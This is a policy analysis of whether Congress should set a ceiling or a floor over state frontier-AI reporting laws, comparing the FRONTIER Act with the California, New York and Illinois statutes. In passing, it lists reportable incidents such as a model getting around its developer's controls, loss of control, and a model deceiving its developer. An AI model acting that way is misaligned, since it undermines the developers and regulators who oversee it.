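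Representative Obernolte backed the ten-year moratorium of 2025 but denies wanting to shut states out of AI regulation altogether. In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026), he said the federal government "needs to go first and define where the lanes are", after which states can experiment within their own lanes. The White House wants a much broader ceiling. In its March framework, it calls for one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones" (quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Unveils National AI Policy Framework*), and would not let states regulate AI development at all.

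Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for tech companies, wants one standard that companies can follow in every state. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective", he told a panel on December 1, as Keith reports. He argues mainly from compliance costs, for which CCIA has published its own estimate. CCIA's support for a national standard does not show that it accepts the duties in the FRONTIER Act, since it was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) called only for temporary preemption while Congress develops a national framework.

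In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposes that Congress adopt the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, strengthen them, and then preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". Until Congress acts, the company wants states to copy one another, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". In September it backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments, while asking Congress for mandatory national rules (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

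Anthropic (2026) set stricter conditions in a policy framework it published in June. It argued that Congress should preempt state law only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals, and then only for the specific functions that regime has taken over. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers. The draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. These areas closely match the three that section 9 of the FRONTIER Act closes to states.

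CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic told Reuters the draft represents its June proposals, but that Bullock considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The June framework recommends allowing 15 days for incident reports, while New York and Illinois allow three.

### No state is the natural home of a frontier model

A developer trains a model once, often with engineers in one state and data centers in others, and then offers the same model everywhere. Obernolte and Trahan relied on this fact when they released their June draft, writing in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50". If a model affects every state in much the same way, no state has better local knowledge of it or a stronger claim to govern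 it. Supporters conclude that Congress, which has constitutional power over interstate commerce, should write the rules for developing frontier models, and that states should regulate matters that differ from place to place.

Economics gives this argument some support. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) draws on the theory that the most local government able to manage a problem should govern it, provided that government also bears the full effects of its policies. Model development fits state control badly by that test. Models are fairly similar products that cost a great deal to create and little to supply to each additional customer, so a developer gains from operating the same way nationwide. The paper finds the case for federal rules stronger for model development than for most uses of AI, where states know the local market.

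They also cite nutrition labeling as a precedent. In the late 1980s many states were considering their own labels, and food manufacturers, which by then sold nationally, asked Congress for a single rule. Congress wrote a strict one that states could enforce but not change. The FRONTIER Act would give state attorneys general a similar role.

However, a national market is a reason for a federal rule of either kind, floor or ceiling. Obernolte and Trahan's complaint that protections now "depend on your zip code" is an argument for extending duties to every state, which a floor would do. To justify a ceiling, its supporters must also show that additional state duties do more harm than good. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, denied this in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler 2025), writing that there was "no evidence" that AI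 companies could not comply with existing laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing before any governor had signed a frontier reporting law, also thought state experiments with transparency might be valuable in the near term.

The argument applies to all three covered subject areas, but it is stronger for some duties than for others. A safety plan or an audit concerns the company as a whole and is the same in Ohio as in New York, while an incident can happen in a particular state. If an attacker uses a model to shut down hospitals in Illinois, that state has an interest in prompt notice that other states do not share.

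### One strict state can set the rule for all

No large developer can easily give up customers in California or New York, and running one set of safety procedures is usually cheaper than running a different set for each state. Developers will therefore tend to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. This subjects people in other states to rules written by legislators they cannot vote out. Supporters of a ceiling conclude that only Congress, where every state has a vote, should set these rules. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* makes this case against California and New York in particular.

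Samuel Issacharoff and Catherine Sharkey made a scholarly version of this argument in *Backdoor Federalization* (2006), a law review article on why Congress and the Supreme Court had been moving disputes from state to federal law. They saw a common concern behind this shift with spillovers, the costs that one state's rules impose on others. When a state awards generous damages against an out-of-state manufacturer, its own residents benefit, while shareholders and customers across the country pay most of the cost. The state therefore has a reason to demand more than it would if it bore the whole cost.

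New York's position fits this account fairly well, because it benefits from early incident reports while companies in California bear much of the cost. California's position does not fit, because the state is home to many of the leading developers and would suffer much of the damage if it drove them away. Its governor vetoed SB 1047, a far more demanding safety bill, in 2024. Reporting rules can also benefit people in other states. When a developer publishes a safety plan because California requires it, researchers in Texas can read it too.

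The Constitution does not generally forbid such spillovers. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the pork industry challenged a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small enclosures. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers outside California. The producers argued that courts should almost automatically strike down state laws whose practical effect is to control commerce in other states. No justice accepted that rule, and the Court dismissed the case by five votes to four.

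Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, told the House Judiciary Committee that state AI laws may be unconstitutional because of the costs they impose on interstate commerce. *Ross* weakens that claim but doesn't rule out such a challenge, since six justices would keep a test that weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. The pork producers in that case still lost, even though their industry expected to spend heavily on new housing for sows. A developer that only had to file another report would probably find it harder to show a serious burden.

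The ruling does not refute the argument for a ceiling, though, because supporters of a ceiling are asking Congress to act, not the courts. The Court acknowledged that Congress could displace California's pork law. Courts will rarely strike down a state law because of its effects in other states, so companies that object to those effects have more reason to seek a federal statute.

Congress has sometimes acted against a single state. Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after the law took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a statute that replaced all such state rules with a much weaker federal one. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress responded this way because Vermont's rule was unusual, experts widely thought it mistaken, and it could realistically have become the national standard.

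The frontier reporting laws do not meet all three conditions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which studied state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice had become law. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs praised the three states for converging on a common core. If a future state law is an outlier, the Vermont precedent suggests that Congress could deal with it then. A supporter of a ceiling could fairly reply that Congress has struggled to pass any AI law and might not act so quickly again.

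California itself imposes a ceiling on its local governments. SB 53 preempts any local rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, could not shorten the state's 15-day deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The clause is broader than section 9 of the FRONTIER Act in one respect, because it covers safety measures as well as information about them.

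Supporters of a federal ceiling can fairly ask why a developer should face 50 state rules if California thinks it should not face dozens of local ones. The comparison only partly supports their case. States create their cities and counties and can generally override them, but states' lawmaking powers do not come from Congress. California also replaced local rules with duties it had already written, and its legislature passes far more AI laws than Congress does, so it can correct an outdated ceiling sooner. Still, the clause shows that a state that wants freedom to exceed federal rules can value uniformity within its own borders.

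The outlier argument supports a ceiling on all three covered subject areas, because one state can set national practice on published plans, audits or reporting deadlines. It is strongest against state rules that would change what a company does everywhere, such as a demanding audit standard. It gives little reason to displace a state law that only requires another copy of a federal report.

### More recipients mean more places to leak

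An incident report may explain how an intruder reached a model's weights, or how a model got around its developer's controls. Another attacker could use that information, particularly before the developer has fixed the weakness. Each additional government office that holds the report adds employees, computers and contractors through which it could leak. On this argument, developers should send such reports only to one well-protected federal office.

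Sending reports to more offices can greatly increase the risk of a leak. Suppose each office has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking a report in a given year. The risk of at least one leak is then 2 percent with one office, about 8 percent with four (1 − 0.98⁴), and about 64 percent with 51. The 2 percent is invented, and real offices would differ, but the risk grows with each new recipient whatever the figure.

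The FRONTIER Act would not do much to reduce the number of governments that receive frontier AI reports. Its ceiling would end the states' own reporting channels, but it would let any state attorney general opt in to receive the federal reports. Only three states have frontier reporting laws today, but all 50 could receive reports under the bill. The federal government would gain control, since the Under Secretary could set security conditions in the rules for opting in. Congress could also set conditions under a floor, by requiring any state that collects such reports to meet a federal security standard.

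Governments can protect reports in other ways. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and Anthropic recommends the same protection at the federal level. A state could also receive a short notice of what happened and who is at risk, while the technical details stay with the federal office. A single federal store is not necessarily safe either, and a breach there could expose every developer's reports at once. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people.

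This argument supports a ceiling only on incident reports. Developers publish their safety plans and model reports, and can remove sensitive details first, so another reader adds no security risk. The confidential parts of an audit raise a similar concern, but Congress could protect them without stopping states from requiring audits.

### Catastrophic risk calls for federal expertise

Lehane argues that states should not have to manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. The White House likewise wants national security agencies to have the technical capacity to understand frontier models, a recommendation in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

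1. The gravest risks from frontier models include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.
2. To judge those risks, a government needs classified intelligence, secure computers and specialists in the relevant fields.
3. The federal government has these or can build them, and no state can match it.
4. States should therefore leave the regulation of catastrophic risk to a federal office.

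The third step is hard to dispute. Fu and Phillips-Robins compare AI with nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial plant, and with medicines, where the Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists. Few state agencies could regulate nuclear plants or medicines in this way.

Bullock shows how a lack of capacity could weaken the state frontier laws. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but its law gives no agency explicit power to define those for AI. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and make rules on conflicts of interest. Bullock makes a similar point about the safety plans that developers publish under California's law. Elon Musk's xAI complies with a brief, general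 plan, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The June draft he was assessing would have let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards.

The capacity argument supports a federal ceiling only if state duties would get in the federal office's way. Sometimes they might. A state could require a developer to publish details of a weakness that federal investigators wanted to keep quiet, or require an audit by methods the federal office had rejected. But sending a state a copy of an incident report would not make federal experts less able to assess it. Bullock himself uses the capacity argument to support a federal regime, not a broad ceiling. He would accept what he calls "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on audits, transparency and incidents only in return for strong federal rules on the same subjects.

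The argument also relies on a federal office that has yet to prove itself. The existing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, evaluates models for national security risks, but in 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that the US government was well behind Britain in technical capacity. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, an Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock takes the episode as proof that Congress needs to act, because officials were improvising with powers meant for other purposes. The episode also gives reason not to assume that federal expertise will be ready when a law passes. OpenAI, which wants the center to lead on frontier safety, advises giving it new responsibilities gradually, as it acquires the staff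 and money for them.

The expertise argument therefore supports a ceiling that takes effect once the federal office can do the work. It applies most strongly to audits, which require technical judgments about whether safeguards are adequate, and to the security details in incident reports. It gives much less support to a ceiling on published safety plans, because reading those doesn't require a security clearance.

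### A ceiling as the price of federal duties

The political argument for a ceiling applies even if a ceiling is not good policy in itself. Any federal reporting law still needs Republican support, and many Republicans and companies will accept new federal duties only if the law also frees developers from state ones. If federal duties with a ceiling are better than none, those who want reporting should agree to the ceiling.

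When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor, called it imperfect but said Congress needed a bill that "can actually pass" and become law, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Bullock describes the June draft as the same kind of exchange. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, had proposed a similar exchange in October 2025. His plan, set out in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, combines federal transparency duties with a three-year bar on some kinds of state AI law.

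History suggests that such deals are normal. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that major preemption laws usually passed when supporters of regulation could join with an industry that feared many state rules more than one federal rule. They say the best time is after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before states have become attached to them. They also note that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field but must also regulate the private parties in it. Companies that want preemption therefore need some federal rules, which gives supporters of reporting duties something to bargain with.

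Whether the deal is worth making depends on what would happen without it. The three state laws already cover the leading developers, so a federal law would mainly help by adding new provisions, such as licensed verifiers and the power to suspend a dangerous model. Its main drawback would be blocking future state laws. Bullock expects states to pass stronger measures as AI risks become harder to deny, and he notes that they have so far legislated much more easily than Congress. A permanent ceiling could leave the country with rules written for the models of 2026. Supporters can answer that future state laws are uncertain too, and that a federal office with rulemaking power could update many of the details itself.

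How much state law a federal bill would preempt is also negotiable. Obernolte and two other Republicans sponsored the July bill even though it would preempt less state law than the June draft, but they got a ceiling with no expiry date. Trahan's November proposal, which sets a floor instead, tests whether Congress will pass the duties without a ceiling. She still needs Republican votes in the Senate, so the Democrats' election victory weakened the argument for a ceiling but did not defeat it.

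This argument can justify a ceiling only as broad as it must be to win the votes. It would support a ceiling over all three covered subject areas if Republican senators insisted on that, but only one deadline and one recipient for incident reports if they would settle for those. So far the White House has asked for much more than either.

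## The case for a federal floor

Supporters of a floor, like many supporters of a ceiling, want Congress to require safety plans and incident reports nationwide. Unlike supporters of a ceiling, they would let states require more, because they doubt that Congress will keep its rules up to date or that a federal office will always enforce them.

### Who supports a floor, and who only opposes preemption

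Representative Trahan co-wrote two proposals for a ceiling before she proposed a floor. In June she defended the first as a way to make the best of the state laws the federal standard for three years, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the idea had brought her "significant pushback" before the draft came out. Roll Call also reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation began running ads against it that same week in Massachusetts, her home state. The group and its allies, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, then gathered thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*.

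The November election probably explains her switch to a floor, since a Democratic majority can pass a bill in the House without Obernolte. In November she still wanted to turn strong state provisions into national duties, as she had in June, but she would now let states go further.

Representative Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus from January, is drafting his own AI testing and disclosure bill that would set a federal floor. In December 2025 he said federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard", but he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) similarly said, at the December 1 panel that Keith covered, that Congress should match the strongest protections states have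 enacted and leave direct conflicts to ordinary conflict preemption.

Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, yet his own HB 286 would have had Utah collect reports about them. The most likely explanation is that he wants Utah to act until Congress does. If so, he might accept a narrow ceiling on frontier reporting once federal duties were in force.

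Many of the people who fought the June draft have never asked for a floor. The 203 state lawmakers who signed the June 16 letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked Congress to reject the draft's preemption clause and offered to collaborate on "thoughtful national policy". Senators Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort, and the signers included Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Most of the harms they listed have little to do with catastrophic risk. They wrote about chatbots that encourage self-harm, models trained on copyrighted work, and discrimination against workers and homebuyers. They also complained that the draft would override state laws without putting a federal framework in their place. That criticism was fair for copyright and discrimination but not for frontier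 reporting, where the draft contained duties much like the states' own. The July bill's narrower clause therefore addresses much of the letter, and some signers may find it acceptable.

Public Citizen and more than 130 other groups likewise asked congressional leaders to reject the June draft, in a letter organized by the campaign group Demand Progress. They argued that states were "the only enforcers in the country" protecting the public from AI harms, according to the Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. The attorneys general of 23 states went further toward a federal law, asking Congress in September to regulate AI "immediately" but not to preempt state laws, as Steele (2026) reports in *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*. A floor would meet most of that request. It would still displace weaker state duties, but a developer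 that meets a strict federal deadline has usually met a looser state one too, so for reporting duties a floor often has the same practical effect as no preemption.

The nation's governors proposed a different approach on November 22. They want the federal government to oversee national and international risks and states to govern the use of AI in fields they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The proposal divides authority by subject but does not specify whether states may set stricter rules than the federal government. Because catastrophic risk from frontier models is national in scope, supporters of the July ceiling could also cite the governors' position.

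### Why a floor is not a ceiling turned upside down

The law professor William Buzbee argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007), an article on risk regulation, that federal floors and ceilings differ in kind. A floor leaves other institutions free to act, including state agencies, legislatures and courts hearing injury suits. A ceiling makes the federal decision the only one, which is why Buzbee preferred to call it "unitary federal choice". If that decision was poor, or has gone out of date, no other institution can make up for it.

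Suppose Congress sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and two years later attackers are using stolen models within hours of the theft. Under a floor, Illinois could shorten its own deadline to 24 hours, whereas under a ceiling every state would have to wait for Congress to act. Other states might also benefit from Illinois's change, because large developers often adopt one procedure for the whole country.

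A federal floor lets states correct a rule that is too weak, but not one that is too strict. If the 72-hour deadline proved too short and developers sent in hasty, misleading reports, no state could extend it. Buzbee's argument for a floor is therefore strongest when a rule that is too weak does more damage than one that is too strict. That is a reasonable assumption about reporting, because an unnecessary report takes staff time, while a missing one could leave other companies open to the same attack. The assumption is less safe for a duty that could delay the release of a useful model, such as an audit that a developer must pass first.

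In *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption* (2008), a paper on environmental law and climate change, Robert Glicksman and Richard Levy ask when a federal ceiling is justified. They start with the reason for having federal rules, which is that states may regulate too little because their pollution drifts elsewhere or because each fears losing industry to a more lenient neighbor. A federal minimum solves that problem, and stricter state rules don't bring it back. A ceiling makes sense when strict state rules are themselves the problem, for instance when states demand different designs for a product that manufacturers sell nationwide.

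States have reason to regulate frontier AI too little, since a state that passes no law can still read the safety plans that California makes developers publish. Frontier models are also national products, so conflicting state demands about how to build them could do real harm. But a reporting duty doesn't require developers to change the model, and they can describe the same model to two governments. Published plans and model reports therefore call for a floor under Glicksman and Levy's test. The case for a ceiling is stronger where one state's strictness can hurt the others. For example, an audit standard could force developers to change their safeguards everywhere. A state could also demand the technical details of an attack, and a leak from its office would endanger people in every state.

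### If the federal office fails

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call in June that state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. The same reasoning applies after Congress has acted, because enforcement can stall too:

1. A federal office may fail to enforce a reporting law. Congress may cut its budget, its leaders may sympathize with the companies, or a new president may have other priorities.
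2. Governments that answer to different voters are unlikely to fail at the same time for the same reason.
3. A ceiling prevents the others from stepping in when the federal office fails, and a floor lets them.
4. Congress should therefore set a floor.

The July bill gives the first premise some support because it concentrates so much authority in one official. According to a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, that official is the Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. A company would need to win over only the Under Secretary's office, and a hostile administration could weaken the whole system by leaving the post empty.

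The second premise relies on the earlier arithmetic about leaks, but for the opposite purpose. Suppose a federal office has a 20 percent chance of ignoring a serious report and three states each have a 50 percent chance. If these failures are independent, the chance that all four ignore it is 2.5 percent (0.2 × 0.5³). These numbers are also invented, and independence is a generous assumption, because a misleading report could fool all four offices and the same companies lobby in every capital. States can also give way under pressure. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast reported. Still, a company that wants to escape state duties has to repeat such a campaign in each state, and it can lose in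 some.

The third premise is the weakest, at least against July's FRONTIER Act. The bill sets a ceiling on state rules but still lets states act as enforcers, so much of the protection that comes from having several enforcers is available without a floor. But the bill doesn't make states independent of federal enforcers, since even a halfhearted federal suit would put state suits on hold.

With a federal floor, state laws would also remain in force if a court struck down the federal duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, notes that nothing in the FRONTIER Act ties its preemption of state laws to those duties. Courts usually remove the invalid part of a statute and keep the rest, so states could be barred from regulating a subject on which no federal duty remained. The advantage of a floor depends on the court's reasoning. If the court held that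 forcing companies to publish safety information violates the First Amendment, state laws that do the same would probably be invalid too. State laws would still apply if the defect was specific to the federal statute, such as the way it gave power to the Under Secretary.

As a backstop, states are most useful for making sure that developers provide information, and much less useful for judging what it means. An attorney general's office can check without AI specialists whether a developer published a plan, filed on time or told two governments different things. It would struggle to judge whether the plan's safeguards would stop someone from building a biological weapon, though it could rely partly on outside auditors. Fiefia told the December panel that Utah lawmakers are looking for a way to require audits without expanding government, which would be hard to combine with hiring specialists.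 Butler questioned whether federal agencies have the expertise and coordination either. But a federal office could recruit specialists once for the whole country, which makes more sense than having several states compete for the same few people.

### Rules that keep up with the technology

Fiefia objected to even a temporary ceiling because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His argument depends on AI changing fast enough to make rules obsolete within a year or two, and on states being able to revise theirs sooner than Congress can. If both are true, a law that stops states from revising their rules will often leave outdated ones in force. State attorneys general also warned Congress in November 2025 that broad preemption could keep them from responding quickly to new risks, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

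Few people dispute the first premise. Obernolte himself supplied evidence for the second in September, when he called getting his bills through the House "a frustratingly slow process", as Saxena reports. California, New York and Illinois had all passed their frontier laws within about a year.

A law that passes quickly may not take effect quickly, though. New York passed its law in 2025, but developers do not have to comply until January 2027. Some legislatures, including Texas's, hold regular sessions only every other year. A federal agency can also amend its regulations without waiting for Congress. The July bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety plans, which is faster than many states could legislate.

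But an agency can only work within its statute, and new risks may call for duties the statute does not contain. Four months after introducing her bill, for example, Trahan proposed adding duties on recursive self-improvement. If Congress had enacted the July text over the summer, a state that noticed the same gap probably could not have filled it, because disclosures about that risk would fall within a covered subject area.

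Speed has a drawback, since a legislator can win attention with a stricter rule whether or not it is more useful. Obernolte and Trahan put versions of New York's shorter reporting deadline and Illinois's audits into the FRONTIER Act, so they evidently thought these provisions worth having, though a developer might see them as states bidding against one another. States have also pulled back. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) found that lawmakers had returned with more targeted bills after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed broader ones. The Demand Progress letter described the few state laws that had passed as "intentionally harmonized".

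Three laws are not much evidence of how 50 legislatures would behave. The threat of preemption may also have helped restrain states so far, because a state that passed an eccentric law would give the industry its best argument for a ceiling. That restraint would weaken if Congress guaranteed that stricter state laws would survive.

### State laws as a spur to Congress

Another argument for leaving states free to regulate is that their laws give companies a reason to put regulation on the national agenda. Roderick Hills, a law professor, made this argument in *Against Preemption* (2007). Members of Congress tend to avoid divisive subjects, and the people who would benefit from regulation are usually too scattered to force a vote. Companies are better organized, but they have no reason to involve Congress while nobody regulates them. Once a few states pass laws, companies ask Congress for one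 national rule, and to get it they must argue in public about what the rule should contain.

Frontier AI has followed this course closely. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have imposed no duties on companies, but by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both proposing federal reporting duties in return for preemption. The states also supplied much of the text. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces the June draft's independent audits to the Illinois bill.

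But Hills was writing mainly about judges. He wanted courts to read unclear statutes as leaving state law in place, so that anyone who sought preemption would have to win it openly in Congress. He did not argue that Congress should refuse to preempt after debating it. His mechanism depends on the possibility of preemption, since companies ask for a national rule because they hope it will replace the state ones. If Congress announced that it would only ever set floors, the industry would have much less reason to ask for federal legislation.

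After a law passes, the effect reverses. Under a permanent ceiling, companies would face no new state laws and would be content with an outdated federal rule. Under a floor, states could keep adding duties, and companies that disliked them would have a reason to return to Congress. Hills's theory therefore supports a floor more strongly as a way to keep a federal law current than as a way to get one passed.

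### Whether states would use their freedom

Matching the strongest state protections, as Butler advises, is a practical answer to the fear of 50 different rules. States have legislated because Congress has not. If Congress adopted and enforced their best provisions, most states would have little reason to write their own laws, and developers would get something close to a single standard without a ceiling.

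This is plausible for states that have no frontier law, since drafting one takes effort and the federal duties would already protect their residents. It is less plausible for California and New York, whose legislators have built reputations on AI and might still want reports sent to their own officials. Butler's fallback would not help developers much in those two states, because conflict preemption would seldom remove an earlier deadline or an extra recipient.

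The prediction that states would hardly ever exceed a strong federal law also creates a problem for supporters of a floor, because a ceiling would then take little from states. Their best reply is that the power to add duties matters if the federal law becomes weak. A state with no reason to act in 2027 might have a good one in 2030 if Congress had not updated the duties or the federal office had lost its staff. The freedom to add duties could therefore be valuable even if states seldom used it in ordinary years.

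### What a floor could cost in votes

A floor does no good if it prevents Congress from passing any federal reporting duty, and a bill with a floor still needs four Republican senators and Trump's signature. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. A floor also gives companies less reason to lobby for the bill than a ceiling would.

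Supporters of a floor can point to Republicans who dislike preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Four months after the White House condemned HB 286, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, as Broadband Breakfast reported. Many factors affect a local race, but defying the administration on AI evidently did not ruin his chances. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that Hendrix cites, 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. None of this amounts to four Senate votes, and a conservative who rejects preemption out of distrust of federal power may reject federal reporting duties for the same reason.

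The three state laws stay in force if negotiations fail, so supporters of a floor can refuse a bad bargain more easily than companies that want relief from those laws. Delay is worse for anyone who mainly wants the new powers that only a federal law would add. Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within the next year.

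## What differing state rules would cost a handful of developers

Only a few companies build frontier models, and both sides of the preemption debate cite that fact. Supporters of a ceiling argue that a few companies selling one product nationwide need one rule, while supporters of a floor reply that such rich companies can afford to follow several.

At the start of December 2026, the cost of differing state rules can still only be forecast, because only California's law is in force. New York's law and the first of Illinois's duties take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

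### How many companies the laws cover

No government yet publishes a list of frontier developers, although New York will have to once its law takes effect. Developers seldom disclose how much computing power they use, so any count is an estimate. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as companies that California's law covers. xAI belongs with them, since it publishes a safety plan under that law. These five almost certainly count as large developers in all three states.

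Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia easily exceed the states' revenue threshold of $500 million a year and train large models of their own, but outsiders cannot confirm that any of those models used more than 10^26 operations. The same is true of the leading Chinese developers, which the laws do not exempt. A reasonable estimate is that the laws almost certainly cover five companies, and perhaps eight to twelve in all.

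The federal count is probably similar. Google and Meta far exceed the FRONTIER Act's highest thresholds, and OpenAI and Anthropic very likely do too. xAI's tier may depend on which related companies count toward its totals. The bill defines an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary", whereas the state laws also include direct control. Read literally, the federal definition would leave out the revenue of a developer's direct parent, which the drafters probably did not intend.

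The federal and state tests can also classify the same company differently. A laboratory that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on AI development over three years would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under any state law. A software company with $600 million in annual revenue could be a large developer under state law but not under the federal bill if it crossed the computing threshold but spent less than $1 billion on AI development.

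The number of smaller frontier developers could grow quickly. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. If it averages 40 percent of that in training, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Many startups can raise that much, and newer chips lower the cost. But the state laws require only a basic model report and incident reports from a startup below the revenue threshold. The civil penalties in California's and New York's laws apply only to large developers, while the FRONTIER Act's penalties would apply to frontier developers of any size.

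The small number of large developers is not in itself a reason for a ceiling, because it limits how much uniform rules would save in total. In most disputes over conflicting state rules, thousands of small businesses bear the cost, but here almost none do.

The floor side's claim is sounder, but a developer's ability to pay does not make the spending worthwhile. In the first days after a break-in, a developer also depends on a few engineers who understand what happened, and it cannot quickly hire more. New York will divide the running costs of its new AI office among large developers, so having fewer of them can raise the cost for each. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies qualified, each would pay an average of $2 million.

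### The four laws compared

SB 53 is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and SB 315 is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The current RAISE Act is a rewrite introduced in the New York State Senate in January 2026 and signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in March. The table compares these laws with the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives. It takes the Illinois penalty from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

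| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began to train, a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year | Same | Same | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending; a higher tier starts at $5 billion and $10 billion |
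| Theft of model weights | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury | Same | Same | Always reportable (stricter than all three) |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury | Same | Same | Always reportable (stricter than all three) |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours (stricter than California) |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
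| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers (stricter than all three) |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation (stricter for long delays) |

The state laws also cover the federal bill's other two kinds of incident: harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer. All four laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That notice goes to law enforcement or, under the state laws, to another suitable authority.

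The federal bill is stricter on most points in the table, but its rules on false statements are narrower. The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The FRONTIER Act penalizes false statements only in particular documents. These include model reports (if the developer made the false statement knowingly), registration filings, and the reports that the largest developers send the government after a verifier's assessment.

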